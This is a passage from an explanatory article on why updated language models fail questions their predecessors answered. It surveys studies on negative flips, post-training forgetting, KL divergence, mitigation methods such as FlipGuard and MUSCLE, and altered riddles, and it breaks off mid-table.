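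With UMBRELA, the most common problem was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail, which accounted for 31.3% of losses. Another 13.9% came from applying the criteria too strictly, such as rejecting a relevant passage because it lacked one minor fact. In 4.6%, the newer model failed to produce a grade in the required format. With EXAM, 33.3% of losses came from marking slightly relevant passages as completely irrelevant. In 18.3%, the newer model's reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted it.

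These categories suggest that many losses came from how a model applied instructions, not from misunderstanding the passage. But Gemini 3.8 Flash was explaining mistakes made by models in its own family, including itself, and it was told which version had been wrong. The researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand, and these agreed with their own. A model's written reasoning also may not show what led to its grade.

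### Retests in science, medicine and code

Few published comparisons follow individual questions through updates of the most capable models. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* (Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) does so for 104 problems from a website that teaches bioinformatics. GPT-4o solved 49 and GPT-5.2 solved 80. GPT-5.2 solved 36 problems that GPT-4o had failed, but failed 5 that GPT-4o had solved. That is a negative flip rate of 4.8% of all problems, or 10% of those GPT-4o had solved. If the two models' errors had been independent, there would have been about 11 negative flips.

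The paper also reports that recent models did worse than first-generation ones in some categories. Two of GPT-5.2's drops, of 14% and 50%, each amounted to one problem, because the categories contained only seven and two problems. GPT-4o also solved fewer problems overall than the older GPT-3.5, which solved 59, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o solved 49 problems through a university chat platform and 52 through OpenAI's programming interface.

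*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tests whether models avoid recommending cancer drugs that a tumour's mutation makes ineffective. GPT-5 accounted for the genetic evidence better overall than earlier GPT models. However, it strongly recommended a drug to which the tumour was resistant, without qualification, in 11.9% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 5.8% for GPT-4o. If GPT-5 and GPT-4o judged the same cases, then in at least 6.1% of them GPT-5 made this mistake and GPT-4o did not.

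A multiple-choice medical exam might not reveal this problem, because its score does not measure whether a model qualifies a risky recommendation. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.8% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, 4.8 points more than GPT-4o. At most 4.2% of the MedQA questions could therefore be negative flips, which GPT-4o answered correctly and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 also gained 4 points on medical genetics questions.

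Test settings can also make a newer model look worse. When *IatroBench* (2026) compared models' answers to medical questions, GPT-4o always returned text, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 sometimes returned nothing. All 14 of GPT-5.4's empty answers and 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 had used the full limit of 2,048 output tokens. The newer models probably used up the limit on reasoning before they reached an answer. These failures don't show that the models lost medical knowledge, but a hospital that kept the same limit after upgrading would still receive empty answers.

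Some studies are designed in a way that cannot detect when a newer model fails questions that an earlier one answered correctly. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 1,041 exam questions, then gave three newer models only the questions that both earlier models had failed. Any change from the earlier results could therefore only be an improvement.

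For code, the clearest counts come from small models. Sheng and Lu compared five updates within model families, using models with seven to nine billion weights, on two sets of short programming problems. On HumanEval, each old version had solved 43 to 125 of the problems analyzed, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those, so each update lost at least 8% of the earlier successes. On MBPP, each old version had solved 121 to 296 problems, and its successor failed 17 to 40 of those, a loss of at least 5.7%.

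In one of these problems, *n* cars drive in each direction along a road, and the program must count how many times cars travelling in opposite directions meet. Qwen2.5 correctly returned *n*², because each car meets all *n* cars coming the other way. Qwen3 incorrectly returned *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the familiar formula for the number of pairs within a single group of *n* cars. The researchers picked this example, like the whale question, after seeing the results.

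Repeating a test can also make an apparent improvement disappear. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models, including several released in 2026, 30 mechanics problems that they had altered to be physically impossible. In two comparisons, the newer version of a model rejected more of these problems than the older version, but only one of the two gaps reappeared when the researchers retested the models.

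### Restraint in giving advice

Some regressions can't be measured by counting wrong answers. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 49 models in conversations with simulated users who were lonely, grieving or otherwise distressed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each conversation on nine qualities, including whether the model held back from offering advice when the user only wanted to be heard.

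From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for this restraint fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). The average of all nine qualities fell by only 0.32 points, partly because GPT-5 improved on others, such as recalling what the user had said earlier. This was the largest drop in restraint among the 26 updates the researchers compared, and the next largest was 0.47 points. GPT-5.4 later recovered 1.71 points.

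GPT-5 could still show restraint when asked to. When the researchers told it to reflect the user's feelings and not give advice unless asked, its score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. Two other AI judges found smaller improvements, of about 1.5 and 1.7 points. The update therefore changed GPT-5's default behaviour without removing the ability, much as GPT-5 mini graded search results differently but still ranked them fairly well.

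The size of the drop depends on AI scores that no human panel checked with the same scoring guide. When the researchers applied the guide to real support conversations, the AI scores correlated at only about 0.40 with participants' own ratings, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. The choice of judge mattered for other updates too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated itself 1.42 points higher than its predecessor for restraint, but two judges from other developers put the improvement at 1.00 and 0.38 points.

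Claude Opus 4.7 at first seemed to score 0.63 points lower than Opus 4.6, but the two models had only four scenarios in common. When both answered the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 points higher. The researchers measured GPT-5's drop on 26 shared scenarios, and they still found a drop of 1.38 to 2.22 points when they used other models to play the user.

Huang and colleagues hypothesize that post-training for helpfulness taught GPT-5 to solve problems when it should have listened. Comparing two finished models cannot test this hypothesis, because the models may differ in many other parts of their training.

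## Experiments that change the training

Researchers can test explanations like Huang and colleagues' more directly by training a model themselves, or by comparing a model with the version it came from. In most of these experiments, the new version is the old one with further training, so a question that only the old version answers correctly is a case of forgetting.

### How a smaller share of the training can cost a skill

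A model trains on many kinds of data, and the training procedure reduces a single number: the average penalty over all of them. If each kind *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of the training mix, and the model's average penalty on it is *L*ᵢ, that number is

*s*₁*L*₁ + *s*₂*L*₂ + *s*₃*L*₃ + …

All the penalties depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that improves how the model handles computer code also slightly changes how it handles recipes and French verbs. The total penalty can fall even if one of the individual penalties rises.

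Suppose that dates in unusual formats make up 2% of the training mix and that an adjustment would raise the penalty on them by 0.5. This is a large increase, equivalent to the probability of the right token falling from 60% to about 36%. But it adds only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the total penalty, so an average improvement of slightly more than 0.01 on everything else outweighs it. If the dates' share falls to 0.5%, the same increase adds only 0.0025, and a quarter of that improvement is enough.

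Each small training step combines the corrections from different kinds of data in proportion to their shares of the mix. Suppose a step based only on dates would improve the model's performance on them by 1 unit, while a step based on everything else would reduce it by 0.01 units. When dates make up 2% of the mix, the combined effect is 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.01, or about +0.010, so the model gets better at dates. At 0.5%, the effect is 0.005 × 1 − 0.995 × 0.01, or about −0.005, so the model gets worse at dates even though it is still training on them.

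As the model gets worse at handling dates, the corrections from date examples usually grow, which eventually stops the decline. When a developer trains a model on only one new task, the training data has no examples of other tasks, so no corrections counteract the damage to them.

Training on one kind of data can also improve a model's performance on another. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions, and its accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose by about six points. The same amount of training on judging the stance of Chinese texts raised it by only about one point. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which skills decline, even though changes in each skill's share of the training data can explain how a decline happens.

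Average scores may not show how many items a model has started to fail. After Qwen3-4B was trained on 256 medical questions, its average accuracy on four other tests rose by only 0.05 percentage points. But 3.56% of the test items went from right to wrong (negative flips), and 3.61% went from wrong to right (positive flips).

### Where post-training loses answers

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tests nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods on 12 public benchmarks covering close to 100 subjects. It measures forgetting as the negative flip rate between each model's versions before and after a stage of training.

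They also corrected for guessing. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. A random pick is wrong (*k* − 1) times out of *k*, so a model with accuracy *a* must have guessed correctly on a share (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions. Some of these lucky answers will turn into errors later even if the model has forgotten nothing. The expected rate is

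*F*_chance = (1 − *a*_before)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*_after)

and the corrected forgetting is the observed rate minus *F*_chance, with a minimum of zero.

For example, suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% with no positive flips. The observed negative flip rate is 10%. Since the model was initially wrong on 20% of the questions, it must have guessed correctly on about 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, so the corrected rate is 8%. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for the same example, which doesn't match their formula.

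The formula probably subtracts too little for chance. It assumes that a question the model once guessed on is as likely as any other to be answered correctly later. If the model still doesn't know the answer and guesses again, it will be wrong 75% of the time, not 30%. Chance would then account for up to 5% of the test instead of 2%.

The table summarises the corrected results. A *base model* is one fresh from pre-training.

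| Stage of training | Examples | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on code or mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate in all categories, higher for mathematics models | Small |
| Training a base model to follow instructions | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, highest for culture and knowledge | Moderate, largest in mathematics |
| Training a base model to reason | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and large for culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
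| Reasoning training after instruction training, with little data | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Low |
| The same, with much more data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner | Low to high, depending on the model | Mixed |

If post-training concentrates on mathematics, code and reasoning, culture and knowledge receive a smaller share of the training, which would explain losses in those areas. Knowing one cultural fact rarely helps with another, so practice on a few would do little to protect the rest. But Harmon and colleagues did not vary the shares, so their results don't test this explanation.

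Most of these stages caused less forgetting than earlier research on learning one task after another would suggest. Larger models also tended to forget less.

### When the model still knows the answer

Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that some they had counted as forgotten were failures to follow instructions. For example, a model specialised in code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with a block of code, which made its answer hard to extract. Showing the model a few examples of the right format reduced the problem.

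Reasoning training sometimes had a similar effect. OpenCodeReasoner models, which learned to reason from a narrow set of programming data, had consistently high forgetting. When the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, they would answer with the number instead of the letter. Other reasoning models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages. A more forgiving way of extracting answers would have counted fewer losses, but these responses would still be failures for a company whose software expects a single letter.

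The OpenThinker reasoning models, which were trained on a broader mixture of data, did not share this weakness. They had low to moderate forgetting and moderate gains. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the broader data explains the difference, but the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

The tests required an answer to every question, so they could not show whether reasoning training makes a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Such a change would be a serious problem in medicine or law, and an accuracy score might not reveal it, because guessing scores at least as well as declining to answer.

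### Losses in default behaviour

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, use the word "forgetting" more broadly, for any systematic change that harms a model's abilities, behaviour or reliability. They sort these into three groups:

- *CAN* covers what a model can do with a good prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- *WILL* covers what it does by default, such as whether it refuses a request and how long its answers are.
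- *HOW* covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as using a required format or keeping to earlier commitments in a conversation.

The researchers started with seven finished models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, and trained them further for legal or medical use. They used two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce worked examples, and they used 60,000 of these, half from the new field. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a model learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. For this they used 126,000 examples, 40% of them from the new field.

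Much of the change didn't show up on standard tests. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. These percentages are relative to the original model's scores, so a drop from 80 to 72 would be a 10% loss.

Across all the models, the largest losses after supervised fine-tuning were in robustness, especially across languages, and in default behaviour. The table shows average changes in some of the measures.

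| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

On prompts that left out necessary information, Llama's willingness to answer fell by 17.5% and Gemma's by 54.9%, because the models refused more often. *CapTrack* counts this as a loss, and for many users it would be. But if a client asks a legal assistant about a contract and leaves out the clause in question, a refusal may be the better response. Shorter answers can also be an improvement. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that whether some of these changes are good or bad depends on the application.

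The drop in coverage is harder to defend. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO to Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the 14.1% loss in coverage became a 4.8% gain over the original model, and the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning had probably changed Llama's default behavior more than its abilities. The drop in restraint in GPT-5 was probably similar, since an explicit instruction reversed it.

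DPO also did less damage when used alone. With training conditions matched, the average loss was 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning.

### What changing the data does

If legal data caused these losses, general data should cause fewer. Thede and colleagues tested this by replacing their legal mixtures with equally large samples from Tulu 3, a general collection of instructions and preferences, and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Models trained on the general data handled rephrased questions better and followed output formats more closely, but they did worse at mathematics and reasoning and refused fewer unsafe requests. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

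Cho and colleagues ran the most direct test of a trade-off between skills. They trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions, then repeated the training with 59 of the questions replaced by practice on older skills. In one version the practice answers came from a copy of the model from before the training, and in another they came from stored data.

| Training examples | Gain on medical questions (points) | Worst loss on other tests (points) |
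|---|---|---|
| 256 medical | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| 197 medical, 59 with the old model's answers | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 197 medical, 59 with stored answers | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Both kinds of practice reduced the worst loss and the medical gain, but the differences are small. On tests of 512 questions, a gain of 1.17 points is six questions, and each row averages only two training runs. The direction fits the arithmetic of shares, but the results are too uncertain to show how much of one skill a developer must give up to keep another.

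The size of each training step can matter more than the choice of examples. When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the Chinese stance task with very small steps, it gained 12.0 points on the task and kept 97.0% of its earlier correct answers on four other tests (a conditional negative flip rate of 3.0%). With steps a hundred times larger on the same data, it lost 2.1 points on the task and kept only 32.9% of those answers (a rate of 67.1%). A loss that seems to come from learning something new may therefore come from poorly chosen training settings.

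These experiments concern training that comes after a model's main pre-training, whereas the Qwen Team changed pre-training itself when it reduced the share of online shopping and social media data in Qwen2.5. The closest comparison is the extra pre-training that produced Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math. That training caused some forgetting in every category, but it added specialised data to an existing model instead of changing the data mix from the start.

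### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can teach a model the same task, but supervised fine-tuning usually uses worked examples from people or another model, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it writes itself. Researchers call training data *on-policy* when it comes from the model in its current state.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on four models with up to eight billion weights. They trained each model on one task and measured the average change in accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and tests of safe behaviour. The supervised examples came from a larger Llama model. The table shows the results for the two largest models, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

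| Model and training task | Supervised: gain / loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
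| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Both papers conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because its data are on-policy. They disagree about whether the distance between the old and new models' answers on the new task predicts how much a model forgets.

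That distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL). For a prompt with possible answers *y*, it is

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(*y*) × log(new(*y*) / old(*y*))

where old(*y*) and new(*y*) are the probabilities each model gives to an answer. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The old model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Reinforcement learning can remove C and leave the balance between A and B as it was, giving 67% and 33%. The divergence is then log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. If the supervised examples always use B, the new model learns to give B every time, and the divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.20. Both new models are always right on this question, but the second has changed much more.

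Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the perfectly scoring model closest to the old one by this measure. The proof covers only the new task, so they tested experimentally whether staying close to the old model on that task preserves other abilities.

The main test used a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The network was then trained further to tell odd digits from even ones, and tested on how much it had forgotten about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, which made many different solutions equally correct. The divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the amount of change in the weights explained at most 58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

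The researchers also worked out which labels would teach the digit task with the least possible divergence and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they changed the divergence on purpose and forgetting changed with it.

The proof concerns KL(new ‖ old), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new), which averages over the old model's answers rather than the new model's. In the digit experiment, KL(new ‖ old) predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

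Chen and colleagues report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. When they removed the penalty for diverging from the old model, a common part of reinforcement learning, forgetting was about the same, except when they trained Llama models on following instructions. That result doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, which also reports training without the penalty and argues that reinforcement learning keeps the new model close to the old one anyway.

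Another of Chen and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with this explanation. They had the original model answer the training questions, then used only its correct answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the example above, this would produce A and B in a ratio of two to one, which is the solution closest to the old model. If the explanation is right, the models should have forgotten little, but they forgot a great deal.

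One possible explanation is that the models did not learn the intended balance of answers. Repeated training on a limited set of answers with large updates can make a model reproduce those answers too strongly, which would increase the divergence. Consistent with this, smaller updates reduced the forgetting, although the models then learned less of the new task. When Chen and colleagues had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. This takes less compute than generating new answers at every training step.

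*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as reducing different directions of the divergence between a model and its target. Supervised fine-tuning samples from the target answers, while reinforcement learning samples from the model's own. Researchers had expected supervised fine-tuning to preserve old abilities better, because it penalises a model for neglecting any answer in the target. To explain their own results, Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with simple curves. When the model was a single hump, moving it towards a new task lost 64% of the overlap with the old ability under the supervised objective and 70% under the reinforcement objective. When the model had one hump for old abilities and another for the new task, the supervised objective lost 12%, while the reinforcement objective moved the new-task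 hump and left the other nearly untouched. The simulation shows how reinforcement learning could forget less, but a language model is far more complicated than these curves.

Other studies suggest that the advantage of reinforcement learning is less general than these experiments imply. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting in released reasoning models whether developers had used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, though the models also differed in their data. The on-policy explanation also does not easily account for the low losses from DPO in *CapTrack*, since DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers. However, when Shenfeld and colleagues tested a related method that used fixed pairs, it caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

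The divergence is still a useful warning sign, because a developer can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk. But it can't identify those abilities, and its correlation with average losses on six benchmarks is weak evidence about rare inputs.

### Attempts to prevent the losses

Developers have known about these losses for years. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, helped to popularise the term *alignment tax* for the loss of performance on standard tests that such training can cause. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI repaired the losses by mixing pre-training data back into the preference training, which gives older skills a share of that training.

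Zhu and colleagues found a severe case of this tax. They applied DPO to Mistral 7B, a freely available model that they had first trained on worked examples. Its average score on six academic tests fell only from 60.5 to 58.6, because it improved on some of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 39.9% to 5.5%, so it must have failed at least 86% of the problems it had solved before (negative flips).

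DPO's penalty depends on the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse answers, so it can decrease even when the better answer becomes less probable. For example, if both start at 10%, and the better one falls to 5% while the worse one falls to 1%, the gap widens and the penalty decreases. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that prevented the collapse in mathematics by keeping the better answer probable.

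The FlipGuard method compares the model with its earlier version throughout training. With DPO, it adds a penalty when the new version gives the better answer a lower probability than the old version did. With reinforcement learning, it adds a penalty when a scoring model rates the old version's answer higher. In both cases, the penalty makes the better answer more probable. Otherwise, training continues as usual.

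With FlipGuard, accuracy on GSM8K after DPO was 24.7%, so about 15 of the 34 lost points were not recovered. Applying the same penalty to every example, without checking for losses, gave 24.0%, so the selective check added little. It helped more on a Chinese dataset about responsible and safe answers. When GPT-4 Turbo compared responses from before and after DPO without either penalty, it preferred the old response 53.6% of the time. This fell to 41.9% with the penalty on every example and 28.0% with FlipGuard.

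Zhu and colleagues count a negative flip when the old response is judged better than the new one, even if the old response is not correct. The rate also depends on the judge. On one general dataset, the rate of negative flips after DPO without FlipGuard was 24.1% with Llama 3 70B as the judge, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 55.9% with a scoring model. FlipGuard improved most skills on a conversation test, but not reasoning.

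FlipGuard protects a model during one stage of post-training. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) instead addresses the case where a company has adapted an old model to its own task and must repeat the work when a new model comes out. Companies often adapt a model by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model for one task.

MUSCLE starts with an adapter for the new model and trains it a little further on the same task. If the adapted model predicts a token correctly, training moves its probabilities towards the new model's original ones; otherwise, it moves them towards the old model's. The method needs both models during training, but only the new one afterwards.

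MUSCLE's best result was for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. Without MUSCLE, accuracy barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of items were negative flips. With MUSCLE, the negative flip rate fell to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%.

MUSCLE also raised accuracy to 79.5%. If the share of the new model's errors that fell on cases the old model got right had stayed the same, this improvement alone would have lowered the negative flip rate to about 7.8%. Roughly 60% of the reduction therefore came from making fewer errors, and 40% came from a larger share of the errors being ones the old model also made. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from the two models.

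MUSCLE helped much less when an update brought a large gain in accuracy. When Microsoft's Phi 1.5 replaced Phi 1, MUSCLE reduced negative flips on a commonsense test by less than 1%, and it lowered the new model's accuracy on GSM8K from 30.0% to 27.0%. Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, so it was a poor model to learn from. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, MUSCLE slightly increased negative flips on HellaSwag, from 3.1% to 3.3%.

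A company would need to train a separate adapter for every task, and the old model could pass on its biases. The experiments also did not cover updates that change the tokenizer, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Matching probabilities token by token is hard when two models split text differently.

Researchers later looked for protection that extends beyond one task. Cho and colleagues saved a copy of the model before the update and had it write practice questions and answers for four older skills. They mixed these with the new training data and tested the updated model on four other skills not included in the practice. On the Chinese stance task, ordinary training lowered average accuracy on those other skills by 4.3 points. With the practice material, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, and the model learned the new task as well as it did with ordinary training. Writing the material and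 training on it took extra work. Practice on only one older skill gave almost no protection.

The models still lost some correct answers when training on medical questions included practice on all four older skills. The smallest model kept 88.7% of its earlier correct answers on those skills, and the largest, which had only four billion weights, kept 96.0%. These losses occurred even though the update used just 1,024 new examples.

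A method that needs less computation is *model merging*, which averages the weights of the old and new versions. Harmon and colleagues found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting, and for one reasoning model, mixing in even a small amount of the old weights severely reduced performance. Thede and colleagues used a different form of merging and found that the closer the merged model was to the original, the less it forgot and the less it improved on legal tasks. Training only a small adapter instead of all the weights led to the same trade-off.

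### From small models to frontier releases

The models in these experiments are small compared with current commercial systems. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models with three billion weights and say that the link between divergence and forgetting has not been tested in frontier models. Harmon and colleagues generally found less forgetting in larger models, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in models of up to 80 billion weights. It is unknown whether either result holds for much larger models.

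A frontier release may also be a newly pre-trained model, as Qwen3 was, and such a model can fail a case its predecessor handled without having forgotten anything. The arithmetic of shares still applies, because a rare skill can fail to develop for the same reason it can decline. But methods that compare a model before and after a stage of training cannot measure the difference between two separately trained models.

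Experiments on small models are more useful for judging whether an explanation is plausible. Huang and colleagues hypothesise that training for helpfulness made GPT-5 quicker to give advice. *CapTrack* makes this more believable, because further training greatly changed its models' default behaviour while leaving much of their knowledge in place, and later preference training reversed some of the changes. But *CapTrack* trained on legal and medical examples, and its models became terser and more likely to refuse, not quicker to give advice. The experiments show that post-training can change defaults this much, but not that it did so in GPT-5.

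To establish the cause of a particular loss, researchers would need versions of the model saved before and after each stage of training, or a second copy trained with one part of the process changed. Developers of closed models have these or could make them, but rarely share them, so outsiders depend on whatever explanation a developer chooses to give, such as the one OpenAI gave for GPT-5.2's writing.

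## Experiments that change the question

Outside researchers who cannot retrain a closed model can still change the questions they ask it. Many take a puzzle that appears all over the internet and change one detail so that the usual answer is wrong. In a well-known riddle, for example, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday.

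The altered riddle is an edge case and also a small distribution shift, because training text contains many copies of the original and few or none of the altered version. The altered version is easier than the original for a person who has never heard the riddle, but it may be harder for a model that has learned the original well.

### How a better model can make more mistakes

One way to see why is to add up the influences on an answer as *log-odds*. If a model gives an answer with probability *p*, the log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Zero means a probability of 50%, and positive values mean the answer is more likely than not.

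In this invented example, two versions of a model answer a familiar question with one detail altered. Each gives either the memorised answer, which is now wrong, or the right one. In the old model, the familiar pattern adds 2 to the log-odds of the memorised answer and the altered detail subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the probability of the memorised answer is 27%. In the new model, the pattern adds 5 and the detail subtracts 4, so the total is +1 and the probability is 73%.

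| | Familiar pattern | Altered detail | Errors on altered question | Errors on original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | +2 | −3 | 27% | 12% |
| **New model** | +5 | −4 | 73% | 0.7% |

The new model gives the detail more weight than the old one did, but the weight it gives the memorised pattern grew even more, so it makes almost three times as many errors on the altered question. The same change helps on the original question, where the memorised answer is right. On a test with nine original questions for every altered one, accuracy would rise from 87% to 92%.

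Real models sometimes combine influences in roughly this way. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on whether someone who needs a car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. A short distance usually favours walking, but the car has to be there. The researchers measured the log-odds of "walk" at different distances, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. The two curves had a similar shape, but the need to bring the car lowered the car-wash curve by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Six of the seven models still preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI. Scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show performance falling from one version to the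 next.

The car-wash question became popular through a social media post. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted it had tried four assistants, and all of them said to walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek giving the same advice and listing reasons for it. These examples cannot show a regression unless someone also asks older versions of the same assistants.

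Results may also depend on the service through which the model is used. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only short instructions for structured reasoning. When two longer prompts included the same instructions, it answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

### Altered riddles and puzzles

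*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect on 30 pairs of riddles like the two cowboy ones. Nine models, none of which used extended reasoning, the paper reports, were given each riddle ten times. On average, they answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles were trick answers where a plain answer would have been correct.

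The researchers also measured how well each model had memorised the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. This is what we would expect from the invented example, because a stronger pattern helps with the original and hurts with the altered version.

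The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of both influences. The calculation below uses accuracy on the original riddles to estimate how strongly the familiar pattern influences the model, and assumes that every wrong answer to an altered riddle is a memorised one.

| Model | Familiar pattern | Altered detail | Errors on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.1 | −1.4 | 43% |
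| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.7 | −3.1 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.2 | −5.0 | 14% |

By this estimate, Opus 4.6 gave the altered detail more weight than Haiku 4.5 did and still made more errors, as the new model does in the invented example. But Haiku 4.5 comes from a line of smaller models and is not the version that Opus 4.6 replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, the same share as Opus 4.6, but got most of the altered ones right, so memorising a riddle does not always lead to errors on its altered version.

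Some of the models' errors may come from reasonable readings of the question. Asking "How is this possible?" about something ordinary suggests that there is a catch. But the researchers allowed for this by accepting unintended answers that made logical sense, and human participants mostly gave plain answers to the same wording.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing a few words or numbers. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons, so they can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one.

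For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also rewrote the easy version with a new setting, such as football fans instead of chameleons, but kept the logic the same. Every model did better on these rewrites than on the versions that resembled the famous puzzle. So the models could solve some problems of this kind, and the familiar wording was part of what misled them.

Both studies included older and newer models. The table gives the percentage correct before and after each change of model. The percentages for the two Flash models cover the 64 puzzles, and those for the other models in that study cover all 97.

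| Change of model | Study | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
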